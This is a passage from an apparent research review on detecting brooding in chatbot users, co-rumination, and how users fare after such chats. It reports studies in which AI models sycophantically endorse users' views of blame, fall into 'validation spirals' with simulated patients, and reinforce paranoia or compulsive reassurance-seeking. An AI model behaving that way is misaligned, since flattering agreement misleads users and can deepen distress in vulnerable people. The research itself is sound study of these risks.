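A chatbot with memory could compare a user's messages with earlier ones. Researchers have suggested or measured several signals that might help, but no one has published a test of any of them against users' own reports of brooding in chatbot conversations.

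| Signal | Closest evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A worry returns with nothing new | Observers' ratings of therapy sessions | Tested in therapy, proposed for chats |
| Suggestions go unanswered | Categories for simulated therapy patients | Proposed |
| The user keeps asking for reassurance | A model's labels on ChatGPT histories | Proposed, with unvalidated labels |
| Messages become more or less specific | Experiments on abstract and concrete thinking | Proposed |
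| Use is heavy at night or recurs over months | ChatGPT histories and depression scores | Tested for depression, not brooding |

The most promising sign of rumination is a worry that keeps returning without new content. *ODRA* (2026), a system that generates artificial therapy sessions, includes a prompt that defines rumination as a repetitive loop of negative thoughts or complaints that doesn't move towards insight or resolution. Observers looked for something similar in the real therapy sessions that Watkins and Roberts describe. But *ODRA*'s patients are simulated, so its definition hasn't yet been shown to work on real people.

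To apply the definition, a model would have to check each message for a new fact, explanation or decision, because a simple measure of similarity would also flag Ruth.

Repetition can also be the assistant's fault. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) uses repeated prompting as a broad indicator that a conversation has not progressed as the user intended. Colin might ask the same thing twice because the reply was vague or missed the point. A detector would have to check whether he got a reasonable answer before counting the repeat as a sign of brooding.

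Unanswered suggestions are even more ambiguous. Suppose the assistant suggests three times that Colin ask the panel for feedback, and he never mentions it. He may be too absorbed in the loss to take it in, he may think it's a bad idea, or he may have already asked and found the answer painful. *ODRA*'s prompt sensibly separates rumination from avoidance and from scepticism about a technique, but any of the three could lead a user to ignore a suggestion.

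To identify reassurance-seeking, Sehgal and colleagues had a model label conversations in which the user asked for validation, especially about whether something was normal, safe or not their fault. The researchers call such labels exploratory and did not validate them. They found that participants who were more depressed sought support in a larger share of the conversations analysed for this (11.3% against 5.3%), but seeking support is much broader than seeking reassurance. A single request for reassurance means little. The same request repeated after a clear answer might matter, but it could indicate worry as easily as brooding.

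The experiments on processing mode suggest that becoming more specific, as Ruth does over the week, would be an encouraging sign. A model could judge specificity better than a word list can, but it would still have to distinguish useful detail from the detail people add when they redraft the same complaint for the tenth time.

In real conversation histories, participants with more depressive symptoms held 14.2% of their conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., compared with 9.7% for other participants. Among people who had used ChatGPT for at least six months, those with more depressive symptoms also had more months in which mental health took up over 5% of their conversations. Sehgal and colleagues point out that such users may look ordinary from one turn to the next. The researchers list anxious rumination, insomnia, shift work and caring for others as possible reasons for the late-night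 use. Someone who discusses mental health every month could be repeating one worry or dealing with several.

### Judging the whole conversation

The case for looking at how a conversation develops comes mainly from research on chatbot safety. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, argue that tests should assess whole dialogues rather than single replies. They are mainly concerned with delusions and suicidal crises, which can develop over days or weeks. Many newer tests last about five turns, while harmful exchanges can run to hundreds. The researchers compare judging only the output to an alcohol programme that targets only people who are already visibly jaundiced. Their argument applies at least as well to brooding, because a question that someone keeps repeating looks ordinary in any one message.

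Simulations give the argument some support. *TherapyProbe* (Chandra, Navneet and Zhang, 2026) tested three open-source mental health chatbots. The chatbots had offered crisis resources in 85% to 92% of cases when a prompt mentioned suicide directly, but all three failed to respond properly when a simulated patient expressed suicidal thoughts indirectly over several turns. The most common failure was a "validation spiral", in which each reply seemed sympathetic but the replies together reinforced the patient's negative thoughts.

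Chandra and colleagues also built an automatic detector, which achieved an F1 of 0.72 for validation spirals. Agreement on the human labels behind that score was much higher than in *ReDepress*, with a kappa of 0.73 compared with 0.17. However, the 150 test segments came from simulated conversations and were chosen to represent each type of failure, so they were tidier than real chats. The detector also assessed the assistant's part in the spiral, and rating an assistant's replies, as models do in *What Users Cannot See* (2026), does not by itself measure how the user thinks.

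*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* also reports that chatbots' concerning behaviour increased over the course of simulated conversations. The increase was more gradual for simulated users with depression than for those with mania or psychosis, so a short test might easily miss it in depression. There is little to compare these simulations with because, as *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) notes, the course of long conversations between people and chatbots remains understudied.

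Morrin and colleagues favour using whole dialogues, but they warn that nobody can reliably read a person's mental state from a transcript. Two users can write similar things while one thinks rigidly and the other flexibly, and in psychiatry the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say least.

### How often the flags would be wrong

Even a fairly accurate detector would make many mistakes if brooding is uncommon. Two figures describe its accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of brooding conversations it flags, and specificity is the share of other conversations it does not flag.

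If users are brooding in 100 out of 1,000 conversations, a detector with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity will flag 80 of those 100. It will also flag 20% of the other 900, or 180 conversations, so most of its flags will be wrong. Raising specificity to 95% would cut the false flags to 45.

| Out of 1,000 conversations, 100 of them brooding | 80% specificity | 95% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 80 | 80 |
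| Brooding conversations missed | 20 | 20 |
| False flags | 180 | 45 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 31% | 64% |

All these figures are assumptions, and a 10% rate of brooding may be too high for a general-purpose chatbot. Sehgal and colleagues' model labelled 2.0% of conversations as containing sustained self-blame, hopelessness or similar thoughts among participants with more depressive symptoms, and 0.7% among the others. If only 20 conversations in 1,000 involved brooding, the better detector would flag 16 correctly and 49 wrongly, so about three-quarters of its flags would be wrong.

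Sehgal and colleagues ran into the same problem with real data when they tried to identify depressed participants. Their model identified 49% of the 195 participants with at least moderate symptoms, and 34% of its flags were correct. It made about 95 correct flags and 184 false ones, even though depression was much more common in this group than brooding is in the example. They conclude that the model is too weak for screening.

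A detector with high specificity can also concentrate its false flags on people who are reflecting. Suppose that 700 of the 900 conversations without brooding are about recipes, code and homework, and the other 200 involve people reflecting on something painful. A detector could leave all 700 alone, wrongly flag 45 of the 200, and still have a specificity of 95%. But it would be wrong about more than a fifth of the conversations with people like Ruth, which it most needs to classify correctly.

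Waiting for more evidence would help if the errors were independent. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are brooding, and a system flags only those whose conversations trigger the weaker detector twice. It would correctly flag 64 people (80% of 80% of 100) and wrongly flag 36 (20% of 20% of 900), so 64% of its flags would be correct. It would miss the other 36 people who were brooding. In practice the gain would be smaller, because whatever made Ruth look like a brooder on Monday would probably do so again on Wednesday.

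### A study that would settle the question

A convincing study would need real conversations, a measure of what users were thinking at the time, and information on how they fared later. No published study of brooding and reflection in chatbot users seems to have all three.

The conversations should come from consenting users with a range of worries, including grief and legitimate complaints, so that a detector could not succeed just by recognising sad subjects. Each user would need several sessions. To estimate a sensitivity of about 80% to within five percentage points, researchers would need roughly 246 brooding conversations from different people:

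1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² = 246

If one conversation in ten involves brooding, that means about 2,460 users. A study of changes over time might need more, because many people's rumination barely changes. In the study by Int-Veen and colleagues, 65% to 80% of participants showed no reliable change in self-reported rumination even after the mock job interview.

Users would answer a few short questions during or just after a conversation. *Rumination as a within-person indirect pathway* used three statements that could be a starting point, including one about wishing that a recent situation had gone better. The three statements measured changes within a person reasonably consistently (0.75, where 1 is perfect) and differences between people more consistently (0.89). *Repetitive negative thinking mediates the relationship between self-esteem and burnout* used five items that also cover self-criticism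 and repetition. Neither set covers reflection, so researchers would have to add questions about whether the user was trying to understand or solve something. They could also use the statement about getting stuck from Funk and colleagues.

*ThoughtTrace* (2026) is a precedent for collecting this kind of information alongside real chats. It pairs people's messages to language models with their own reasons for writing them and their reactions to the replies. Asking users about their reasons and reactions could itself interrupt brooding, so the study should ask only a random half of them and compare how the two groups' conversations develop.

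Several trained readers would then judge the same conversations without seeing the users' answers. Some would see one message, some a whole session and some the full history, and the models would receive the same three versions. This would show how much seeing the trajectory helps people and models judge. Given what happened in *ReDepress*, the researchers should publish how the readers split on each conversation as well as the majority view.

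The models' instructions should be final before anyone looks at the results, and the main test should use people who played no part in developing those instructions. This matters because two of Stallman and Haeffel's prompts worked twice on the original students but failed on new ones. The detector would also have to outperform two simpler methods, a mood score and asking users directly whether they feel stuck. Comparing it with the mood score would show whether it was merely picking up distress. If the direct question works as well as the model, a service has little reason to search people's histories for signs of brooding.

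Researchers would follow up after a few weeks and again after several months, asking about depression, sleep, whether the same matter still troubled the person and whether they had done anything about it. The detector's labels should predict these outcomes among people who began equally depressed. Otherwise the detector might only be identifying those who were already unwell. For rare and serious events such as self-harm or hospital admission, Morrin and colleagues propose linking donated transcripts to health records, with consent and strict limits on access.

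## Co-rumination and the way assistants reply

A sister who listens to Colin every evening, takes his side and asks for more details could keep him brooding without meaning to. Psychologists call it co-rumination when two people repeatedly discuss one person's problems and focus on the negative feelings. Among teenagers, it is associated with closer friendships and more depressive symptoms, although it may not cause the symptoms. Chatbots can behave in some of the same ways. They sometimes agree with a user's account of what caused a problem or who is to blame, and ordinary readers often don't notice.

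### Close friends and low moods

Rose (2002), in *Co–Rumination in the Friendships of Girls and Boys*, brought together two lines of research that seemed to conflict. One found that telling friends about oneself leads to close relationships, and the other that dwelling on unpleasant topics leads to emotional difficulties. Friends discussing a problem may be doing both. Rose surveyed 608 pupils between the third and ninth grades. According to Calmes and Roberts (2008), in *Rumination in Interpersonal Relationships*, she found that co-rumination helped to explain why girls were more distressed than boys and also more satisfied with their friendships.

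In Rose's questionnaire, people rate 27 statements about how they talk with their closest same-sex friend, from 1 (not at all true) to 5 (really true). The statements cover talking about problems at length, going back over them, speculating about them, encouraging each other to keep talking, and dwelling on negative feelings. A single total therefore combines how much friends talk about problems with how much they dwell on negative feelings.

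That mixture may hide an important difference. For *An observational study of co-rumination in adolescent friendships* (2014), researchers studied 314 pairs of friends. Dwelling on negative feelings went with symptoms such as anxiety and depression, but the other four parts of co-rumination went with better friendships. If this holds for chatbots, a long conversation about a problem is less of a worry than one that lingers on how bad the user feels. (Depressed teenagers also have more negative feelings to dwell on, so the symptoms may come first.)

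It is harder to show that co-rumination leads to depression. *Co-Brooding and Co-Reflection as Differential Predictors of Depressive Symptoms and Friendship Quality* (Bastin, Vanhalst and colleagues, 2017) cites studies in which it predicted later increases in depressive symptoms and first episodes of clinical depression. In one six-month study, it predicted more symptoms only in girls. But *Clarifying co-rumination*, which followed 83 girls in early adolescence, found that those who co-ruminated more had more symptoms at the time, but that their symptoms changed no differently from the other girls' afterwards.

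*More benefits than costs* (2025) surveyed 510 Dutch adolescents four times, comparing each teenager with their own usual level as well as with others. Teenagers who generally co-ruminated more were more depressed and had better friendships. When a teenager co-ruminated more than usual, the friendship was better but the depressive symptoms were no worse, and co-rumination did not predict later changes in either. The link with depression may therefore come more from differences between teenagers than from an effect of co-rumination. Four surveys could still miss an effect that lasts only an evening.

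Having people to confide in does not seem harmful in itself. Malamut and Andrews (2026), in *Identifying Problem-Talk and Co-rumination in Adolescents’ Social Networks*, asked 579 Finnish pupils which classmates they discussed problems with, and then how they talked with each one. Pupils with more confidants had slightly fewer symptoms of anxiety and depression (a standardised coefficient of −0.12), while those who co-ruminated more with their confidants had more symptoms (0.22). Pupils who had more confidants or co-ruminated more also felt closer to their friends. The link between having more confidants and fewer symptoms was less stable. In a second survey a few weeks later, it was significant only after adjustment for age and gender.

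Bastin and colleagues tried to divide co-rumination into co-brooding and co-reflection, as Treynor and colleagues had done with rumination. Their co-brooding statements include trying to work out "every one of the bad things that might happen", and their co-reflection statements include discussing "all of the reasons why the problem might have happened". Among 313 Flemish pupils, girls who co-brooded more had more depressive symptoms (0.41), and girls who co-reflected more had fewer (−0.38). Neither association differed reliably from zero in boys.

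This is fragile evidence for having a chatbot encourage reflection. Pupils who used one style also tended strongly to use the other, and each figure holds the other style constant. That kind of adjustment can make reflection look beneficial when it is not. Adding both scores did not improve the prediction of depressive symptoms over two months. Girls analyzed separately showed small effects in the expected directions, but these disappeared when the researchers used the original symptom scores instead of mathematically transformed ones. An earlier study by the same group had found both effects over three months.

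### How support can become a loop

Suppose Colin rings his sister on the night he hears about the promotion. Their conversation could become co-rumination in four steps:

1. He tells her what happened and how awful he feels.
2. She agrees with his account and adds that the firm has never appreciated him.
3. She asks for more: who was on the panel, and had they already made up their minds?
4. Answering reminds him of other slights, so he feels worse and has more to tell her.

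*Co-rumination mediates contagion of internalizing symptoms within youths' friendships* reports on 274 pairs of friends over six months, in which one friend's depressive symptoms tended to spread to the other. The paper attributes part of this spread to co-rumination, but none of it to ordinary self-disclosure.

The observational study provides direct evidence for the third step. Friends responded to each other's problems with questions and supportive remarks, which drew out more talk about problems. For the fourth step, *Effectiveness of a blended school-based mindfulness program for the prevention of co-rumination* cites evidence that negative feelings rise during such conversations, particularly when nobody tries to move towards distraction or solving the problem.

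This research supports the second step least, because a "supportive remark" can express sympathy alone or agree with what the other person believes. Saying "That sounds miserable" acknowledges Colin's feelings, while saying "They had it in for you" accepts his theory about the panel, which may be wrong.

Ordinary support can begin the same way. Colin's sister might comfort him and ask what happened, then ask what he wants to do, or whether he has eaten. She might also say that she isn't sure the panel had decided in advance. Unlike co-rumination, this conversation moves beyond the complaint, but nobody could tell that from her first sympathetic reply. Her questions about detail are ambiguous too. Ruth found her weak budget answer by going back over the interview, so "What did they ask you?" can start an inquiry as easily as another round of complaint.

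Researchers have begun to apply the term to chatbots. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) analysed simulated therapy conversations in which the patient had severely deteriorated, and identified co-rumination as the main cause. The AI had elaborated on the patients' bleak metaphors until it was treating them as facts. This usefully describes how a conversation can go wrong, but it comes from simulated patients and only from conversations that ended badly. A chatbot may elaborate on metaphors just as often in conversations that end well. Treating a metaphor as fact is also quite different from what Rose measured in friends.

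### Soothing, reframing and endorsement

Vivienne Bihe Chi and colleagues examined the agreement step much more closely in *What Users Cannot See*. They gave GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, 2,991 Reddit posts, half from forums for venting and half from forums for advice. The model answered each post three times, once with no special instruction, once as a close friend of the writer and once as the writer's licensed therapist. Two other language models rated the roughly 9,000 replies for nine behaviours.

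A statistical analysis sorted the behaviours into three groups. Soothing covers comforting users, calming them and affirming their worth. Reframing covers offering another interpretation, explaining a reaction in psychological terms and disagreeing about blame. Endorsement covers agreeing about causes or blame, and raising the emotional intensity. In reply to Colin's first message, "It makes sense that this hurts" would be soothing, "The panel may have been split" would be reframing, and "They'd obviously chosen someone before you walked in" would be endorsement.

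Each of the soothing behaviours appeared in 80% to 93% of replies, each reframing behaviour in 68% to 85%, and each endorsing behaviour in 19% to 40%. Soothing and endorsing were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.04. This is perhaps the study's most useful result, because it means a model can comfort someone without adopting their view of events.

Both personas made replies more soothing but moved the other two behaviours in opposite directions. The table shows the change from the default replies in standard deviations.

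| Persona | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | +0.35 | −0.08 | +0.21 |
| Therapist | +0.48 | +0.22 | −0.10 |

The gap of 0.31 between the personas on endorsement is modest, but it came from changing a few words in the instructions. It widened to 0.43 when the researchers adjusted for reply length. In the friend persona, the model was more likely to state other people's motives or the likely outcome as fact (by 13 percentage points) and to agree about who was at fault (by 7 points).

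The friend persona was no more likely than the therapist persona to intensify the emotion or extend the focus on distressing material, which happened in 19% of replies overall. This behaviour is the closest to the dwelling that was associated with symptoms in the observational study. The friend persona made the model more agreeable but no more likely to dwell on distress, so it strengthened only part of co-rumination.

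### Venting gets more agreement

Replies to venting posts were more soothing than replies to requests for advice (by 0.58 standard deviations) and contained more endorsement (by 0.31). The difference in endorsement fell to 0.23 after controlling for the posts' length, negativity, topic and level of conflict. The gap between friend and therapist was also wider for venting. One likely reason is that someone who is venting has usually reached a conclusion that the model can agree with, while someone asking for advice is still undecided.

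Chi and colleagues also compared the language people used when venting and when asking for advice. The 178,858 posts came from 14,040 people who had written in both kinds of forum, so the differences don't simply reflect different people. When venting, people used more all-or-nothing language (0.66 standard deviations) and more language suggesting anger, anxiety or depression (0.56 to 0.82). They also said "I" slightly more (0.20). When asking for advice, they were more tentative (0.34), used more words for thinking things through (0.32) and insight (0.26), and sounded more cooperative (0.41).

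Some of the words also appear in the research on processing mode. "Why", "hate" and "wish" were more common in venting, and "how", "what" and "should" in requests for advice. Colin's "Why does this always happen to me?" has the "why" and an all-or-nothing "always". On average, then, someone who writes like Colin can expect more agreement than someone who writes like Ruth, though Colin would probably benefit more than Ruth from hearing another view.

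However, venting differs from brooding. Someone can write one furious post about a landlord and then forget the matter, while someone else can ask for advice on the same decision every night for a month. The forums also set expectations about how to write. The researchers did not measure rumination, so the differences in language cannot identify who is brooding.

The scoring creates another difficulty for brooding, because people who brood often blame themselves. If Colin wrote that he was a failure, agreeing would count as endorsement, while "You didn't do anything wrong" would count as reframing. A modern chatbot is far more likely to reframe. It would more probably endorse his claims about his employer's motives or his own prospects. The published averages combine these cases, so they don't show how often the model supports a user's harsh judgement of himself.

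### What ordinary readers miss

To check the ratings, Chi and colleagues had two clinically trained people score 60 of the replies. They also recruited 94 American adults without clinical training, each of whom read one post and its three replies. These lay readers did not know which persona produced each reply, or that an AI had written it. The first two rows of the table show agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect. The third row covers the behaviours that both trained raters marked as present, and shows how many of them a majority of lay readers also found.

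| | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the two trained raters | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Agreement between lay readers | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Found by most lay readers | 86% | 67% | 60% |

The lay readers found 18 of 30 instances of endorsement (60%). With so few instances, the true detection rate could plausibly lie between 42% and 75%. The readers seldom saw endorsement where both trained raters agreed there was none, so they were overlooking real instances rather than guessing at random.

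Even the trained raters agreed on endorsement at only 0.40, with a plausible range of 0.04 to 0.64, so the correct answers are uncertain, as in *ReDepress*. Both experts agreed on the 30 instances, so these were probably among the clearer examples, but lay readers still missed 12 of them. The two language models matched the average of the trained raters fairly well (0.63 and 0.65), but they may miss the same things as the model whose replies they are judging.

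Lay readers rated the three sets of replies as about equally helpful: 2.73 out of 4 for the default, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist. Developers train chatbots partly on such judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people score or compare replies, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they favour. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, argue that approval is a poor measure of long-term wellbeing, since people tend to like hearing that they are right.

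The helpfulness ratings suggest a milder problem. If people can't see endorsement and don't mind it, nothing in their preferences would lead training to reduce it, but that alone would not make models more agreeable over time. However, a study of 94 people could easily miss a slight preference for endorsement that would affect large-scale training. Suppose people choose the more endorsing of two replies 52% of the time. Chance typically shifts the result by about five percentage points in 94 comparisons, which would hide the preference, but by less than a fifth of a point in 100,000.

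Chi and colleagues looked only at first replies, and they did not measure how people felt or behaved after reading them. A loop needs several turns, and a model that endorses a user's theory in its first reply might question it in its third. Endorsement is also not always a mistake. If Colin's firm really does pass over people his age, a reply that treats this as merely his interpretation could be wrong and hurtful. The researchers make a similar point and recommend calibrating agreement to the evidence available to the model.

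Dohnány and colleagues simulated longer conversations. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played a worker with some degree of paranoia and another played the chatbot, in 300 conversations of ten turns each. Paranoia on either side increased paranoia on the other. This shows that such a loop is possible between two copies of a now-old model when researchers instruct some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia. A real user might respond differently from the simulated worker, for example by getting bored or disagreeing.

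### Sycophancy in quarrels

Endorsement overlaps with sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users when agreement is unwarranted. Most experiments on sycophancy in personal matters concern quarrels and how certain users are that they are right. Brooding is a different problem, since a model can sycophantically reassure someone about a quarrel that they never dwell on.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who read sycophantic replies about a hypothetical conflict were 28% less willing to repair it than people who read non-sycophantic ones. When participants chatted with a model themselves, the difference was 10%. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person less often and were less likely to consider that person's point of view, which may partly explain the effect. Participants still trusted the sycophantic model more, rated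 its replies higher and were more inclined to use it again.

The work later appeared in *Science*. According to The Next Web's *AI chatbots are quietly becoming the uninvited third person in people's relationships* (2026), it found that 11 leading models were 49% more sycophantic than people. In experiments with more than 2,400 participants, a single conversation made users more convinced that they had been right.

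Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one that offered several perspectives without taking sides. In a study of 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic AI did not make them blame the other person more or make them worse at taking that person's perspective. This is compatible with the finding that sycophantic AI makes people less willing to apologise, because someone may become less willing to apologise without blaming the other person more.

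Ibrahim and colleagues also had 500 people try three unlabelled AIs, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, then choose one to continue with. Just over half (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging AI more often said it gave the most objective advice. Here people did prefer agreement, so training on their choices would push a model towards it.

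Over three weeks of conversations, participants with the sycophantic AI felt increasingly understood by it, even though it kept no memory of earlier sessions. Compared with participants who had the neutral AI, they spent no less time with other people but were slightly less satisfied with those interactions (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7). This resembles the friendship side of co-rumination, in which agreement feels like closeness.

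One result fits the idea of a loop less well. After a single conversation about a personal problem, people who had used the sycophantic AI felt more strongly that they had already talked it through enough (by 0.26 standard deviations). If agreement made people want to keep talking, they should have felt this less strongly. But the question was about talking to a friend or relative next, so Colin might feel no need to ring his sister and still return to the chatbot the following night. None of these experiments measured rumination.

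### Repeated reassurance

Reassurance can also keep a worry going, and this is easy to confuse with co-rumination. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) have unwanted, distressing thoughts and feel driven to repeat acts that relieve the distress, which can include asking for reassurance. A man who fears that he hit a cyclist on the way home might ask his wife whether he would have noticed. She assures him that he would have, and he relaxes, but an hour later he asks again.

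On the usual clinical account, the relief that reassurance brings is the problem, because it rewards the person for asking and gives them no practice at living with doubt. Therapists therefore often help relatives to stop providing answers. Reassurance-seeking makes people feel better for a short time, whereas co-rumination tends to make them feel worse while they are talking.

A good reply depends on this difference. Another interpretation might help Colin dwell less on "What is wrong with me?" Telling the man in the car "You would have felt the impact" also offers another interpretation, but it gives him the reassurance he is seeking. An assistant that reframed every worry could therefore help some users who brood while reinforcing another user's compulsion.

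A chatbot could keep giving reassurance however many times a user asks for it. In *Is AI making your crisis worse?* (2026), the clinical psychologist Goichman-Magril warns that empathy and reassurance from chatbots can reinforce unhealthy patterns. She draws on simulated conversations, in which the most worrying replies involved psychosis and mania. This evidence makes her warning plausible for OCD but does not show how people with OCD respond to a chatbot.

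### How far a chatbot resembles a friend

The comparison with friends works best at the start of a conversation, when a user describes a problem, the chatbot replies warmly and often agrees, and the user feels understood. The comparison is weaker after that, and not all of the differences make the chatbot more dangerous.

Friends eventually get tired of listening. Colin's sister will want to sleep or tell him that he said all this on Wednesday, and either would interrupt him. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLMs as Oracles* that a model may encourage rumination by continuing to analyse unanswerable questions, such as whether a past decision was right, but they did not test this. A model that keeps responding could also help a widow whose friends have stopped asking about her husband, so the behaviour is not a fault in itself.

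Cheng and colleagues also cite research showing that language models rarely ask clarifying questions where a person would. Friends' questions help keep co-rumination going, so a chatbot that asks fewer of them may draw out less of the problem. If it prolonged Colin's brooding, it would more likely do so by accepting whatever he says and answering at length than by asking him questions.

A chatbot also has no problems of its own to share. Co-rumination is usually mutual. Malamut and Andrews found more of it between pupils who each named the other as a confidant (3.61 out of 5) than between pairs where only one did (3.09). Depression can't spread between a user and a chatbot as it can between friends, which removes one of the risks. But Colin also loses the relief of hearing about someone else's week.

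*It Takes Two to Co-ruminate* (2025) suggests that co-rumination brings fewer benefits when it is one-sided. Researchers recorded 85 pairs of student friends discussing a problem for eight minutes. Both friends then watched the recording and rated their own part in the rumination every 30 seconds. When both were stuck in rumination, they found each other more responsive and thought the problem was closer to being solved. When only the person with the problem was stuck, only that person thought so. A conversation with a chatbot is always closer to the one-sided kind.

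Most of this research concerns teenagers and their best friends, so it may not carry over to adults like Colin. An adult who uses a chatbot for ten minutes after work is in a different position from a 14-year-old who sees the same friend all day.

Finally, developers can instruct a chatbot in ways nobody can instruct a friend. Goichman-Magril describes a study of 810 simulated conversations in which replacing a single reply with a more measured one, at the point where the conversation was getting worse, improved the exchanges that followed. Users can give instructions too, so Colin could ask the chatbot to point out when he repeats himself, which he might find easier to hear from a program than from his sister. But he could also tell it to take his side or, as Dohnány and colleagues note, start a new conversation if he dislikes its manner. Short instructions have a limited effect as well.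 Telling GPT-5.6 to act as a therapist lowered its endorsement by only a tenth of a standard deviation.

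## How users fare after talking problems through with a chatbot

People tend to feel better right after telling a chatbot about a problem, sometimes better than people who write about one alone. Studies lasting weeks or months are less encouraging. Personal or heavy use often goes with loneliness and depression, but much of that link could arise because distressed people use chatbots more. Hardly any of this research measured rumination, so it offers little evidence on whether these chats reduce brooding.

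### Chatting compared with journaling

*Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Heffner, Qin and colleagues, 2025) compared talking to a chatbot with journaling on twelve topics, including gratitude, regret and a time when people had felt very low. 334 people each had three conversations of about five minutes on topics drawn at random. Another 193 people wrote about all twelve topics, for about a minute each. After every conversation or entry, participants rated how happy they were at that moment, from 0 to 100.

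For nine of the twelve topics, people were happier after chatting with a chatbot than after journaling, and the gap was generally wider for more unpleasant topics.

The researchers also had a language model score the tone of the messages from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive). The chatbot's tone tended to mirror the user's, and was 0.59 points more positive for each extra point in the user's score. It was also more positive than the user's in 90% of cases. On unpleasant topics, both became more positive as the conversation went on, as if the chatbot were drawing users towards its own tone. In conversations about regret, however, users' tone did not change between their first and last messages. Regret is probably the topic closest to Colin's wish that the interview had gone better.

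Heffner and colleagues explain the benefit through sentiment prediction errors, the difference between a message's actual tone and its expected tone. They set the expected tone at neutral (5) for a user's first message, and at the tone of that first message for later ones. If someone opens at 2 and ends at 6, the first error is −3 and the last is +4. Both the first and last errors predicted happiness afterwards, so on this account a hopeful ending makes up for part of a gloomy start. But people whose mood was already lifting would also write more cheerfully, so feeling happier may have caused the change in tone.

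Participants did not rate their happiness beforehand, but the two groups' opening words were similar in length and tone, which suggests that the groups started out alike. A bigger problem is that the journal entries averaged only 12 words, far less than most people would write in a diary after losing a promotion. The chat group also had about five minutes between recalling an event and rating their mood, while the journaling group had about one, so the extra time may explain some of the difference.

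### Venting, anger and sadness

*AI-assisted venting can boost psychological well-being, study suggests* (Dolan, 2024) describes an early experiment in which Meilan Hu and colleagues asked 150 students in Singapore to vent about a recent irritation in two sessions a week apart. In one session, the students wrote in a Word document for ten minutes. In the other, they told a chatbot about the irritation as if texting a friend. Half the students wrote first, and the other half chatted first.

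Students felt less angry and frustrated after using the chatbot than after writing, but the chatbot had no such advantage for low-arousal emotions such as sadness, which leave people less agitated or energised than high- and medium-arousal emotions such as anger and frustration. Students also felt no less lonely and no better supported after the chatbot. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025), a research review, adds that their stress did not significantly improve.

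If this holds more widely, a chatbot might help someone who is furious with a landlord more than it helps Colin, who is mostly sad. But the students had to choose something irritating, so they may have had little sadness to relieve.

*Emotional Support through AI* (Hu, 2026) reports a later experiment in which 279 people vented to an AI that some of them believed was a person. Stress and loneliness fell and perceived support rose by similar amounts in both groups. Because both groups used the same chatbot, the improvement could have come from venting of any kind. The result therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with the first experiment, which compared a chatbot with writing.

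Simple before-and-after studies have the same weakness. In *The Effect of Interaction with the Artificial Intelligence Model "ChatGPT" on Mood*, 28 people reported better moods after chatting for eight to ten minutes. Such comparisons would be even harder to interpret outside the laboratory, because people often open a chatbot when they feel worst and would probably feel somewhat better half an hour later without it.

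Experiments that assign everyone to a chatbot also leave out the user's choice. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) asked participants whether they would rather share a recent emotional experience with a person or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. The human partners were strangers, and the AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in another. After five minutes of texting, only people who had said they preferred the AI rated its support as better than a human's. An average across everyone would therefore understate what willing users get from a chatbot and overstate what reluctant users get.

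### Why relief is a poor measure of brooding

Suppose Colin rates his happiness at 35 before a chat and 55 after it. The chatbot may have distracted him from the promotion, much as thinking about the Statue of Liberty distracted Lyubomirsky's low-spirited students. It may have soothed him or helped him decide what to do about his job. Any of these could produce the 20-point rise, but they would probably affect the rest of his week differently.

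Brooding is a pattern over time, so a rating taken as the chat ends comes too early to show whether the chat reduced it. Researchers would have to find out how often "What is wrong with me?" came back to Colin that night and the next day, how long it lasted and whether he could put it aside. In one of Watkins's experiments, the harmful effects of writing about "why" were measurable twelve hours later.

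Relief might even strengthen the habit, as it can for the man who keeps asking whether he hit a cyclist. But useful reflection may bring no relief at first. When Ruth realises that she went into the interview without any figures, she may feel worse that evening and do better at her next interview. In an experiment that measured only momentary happiness, her reflection would appear to have failed.

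### A career programme with and without an agent

A trial by Serena Soh and colleagues followed people for longer and used a stricter comparison. Young adults spent four days reflecting on their careers, doing one activity a day. They chose a career goal, picked an obstacle and a way to deal with it, planned three steps, and imagined their future selves and the people who would support them. The researchers randomly assigned them to do this either by talking with a GPT-4o agent or by answering nearly identical questions in a static online form.

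The team ran the trial twice in 2025, first with 165 students and then with a national US sample of 277, of whom 224 finished. Participants answered surveys before and after the programme and again a month later. Daily surveys showed benefits from both versions. The table compares people who used the agent in the larger study with those who used the form, in standardised coefficients. All rows but the last describe the end of the programme.

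| Outcome | Agent compared with form |
|---|---|
| Exploring options in depth | −0.08 |
| Identifying with one's commitments | −0.07 |
| Committing to a career | −0.07 |
| Making commitments in general | −0.05 |
| Sense of purpose and meaning | −0.08 |
| Career doubt | +0.04 |
| Career flexibility | +0.06 |
| Exploring a range of careers, one month later | +0.13 |

The programme also improved people's daily mood less when they used the agent. These differences are small, and some may not be bad. A person who learns that a plan doesn't suit them ought to become less committed to it, and the trial could not distinguish that from needless doubt. But the agent would cost more to run than the form, and it had no clear advantage in helping people explore careers and commit to one, which was the programme's aim.

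The amount of writing does not explain the result, since people in both groups of the larger study wrote about 1,400 words each over the four days. The researchers who ran the trial suggested that writing alone leaves people feeling more in control of their own conclusions, but they had not examined the conversations.

### Praise without challenge

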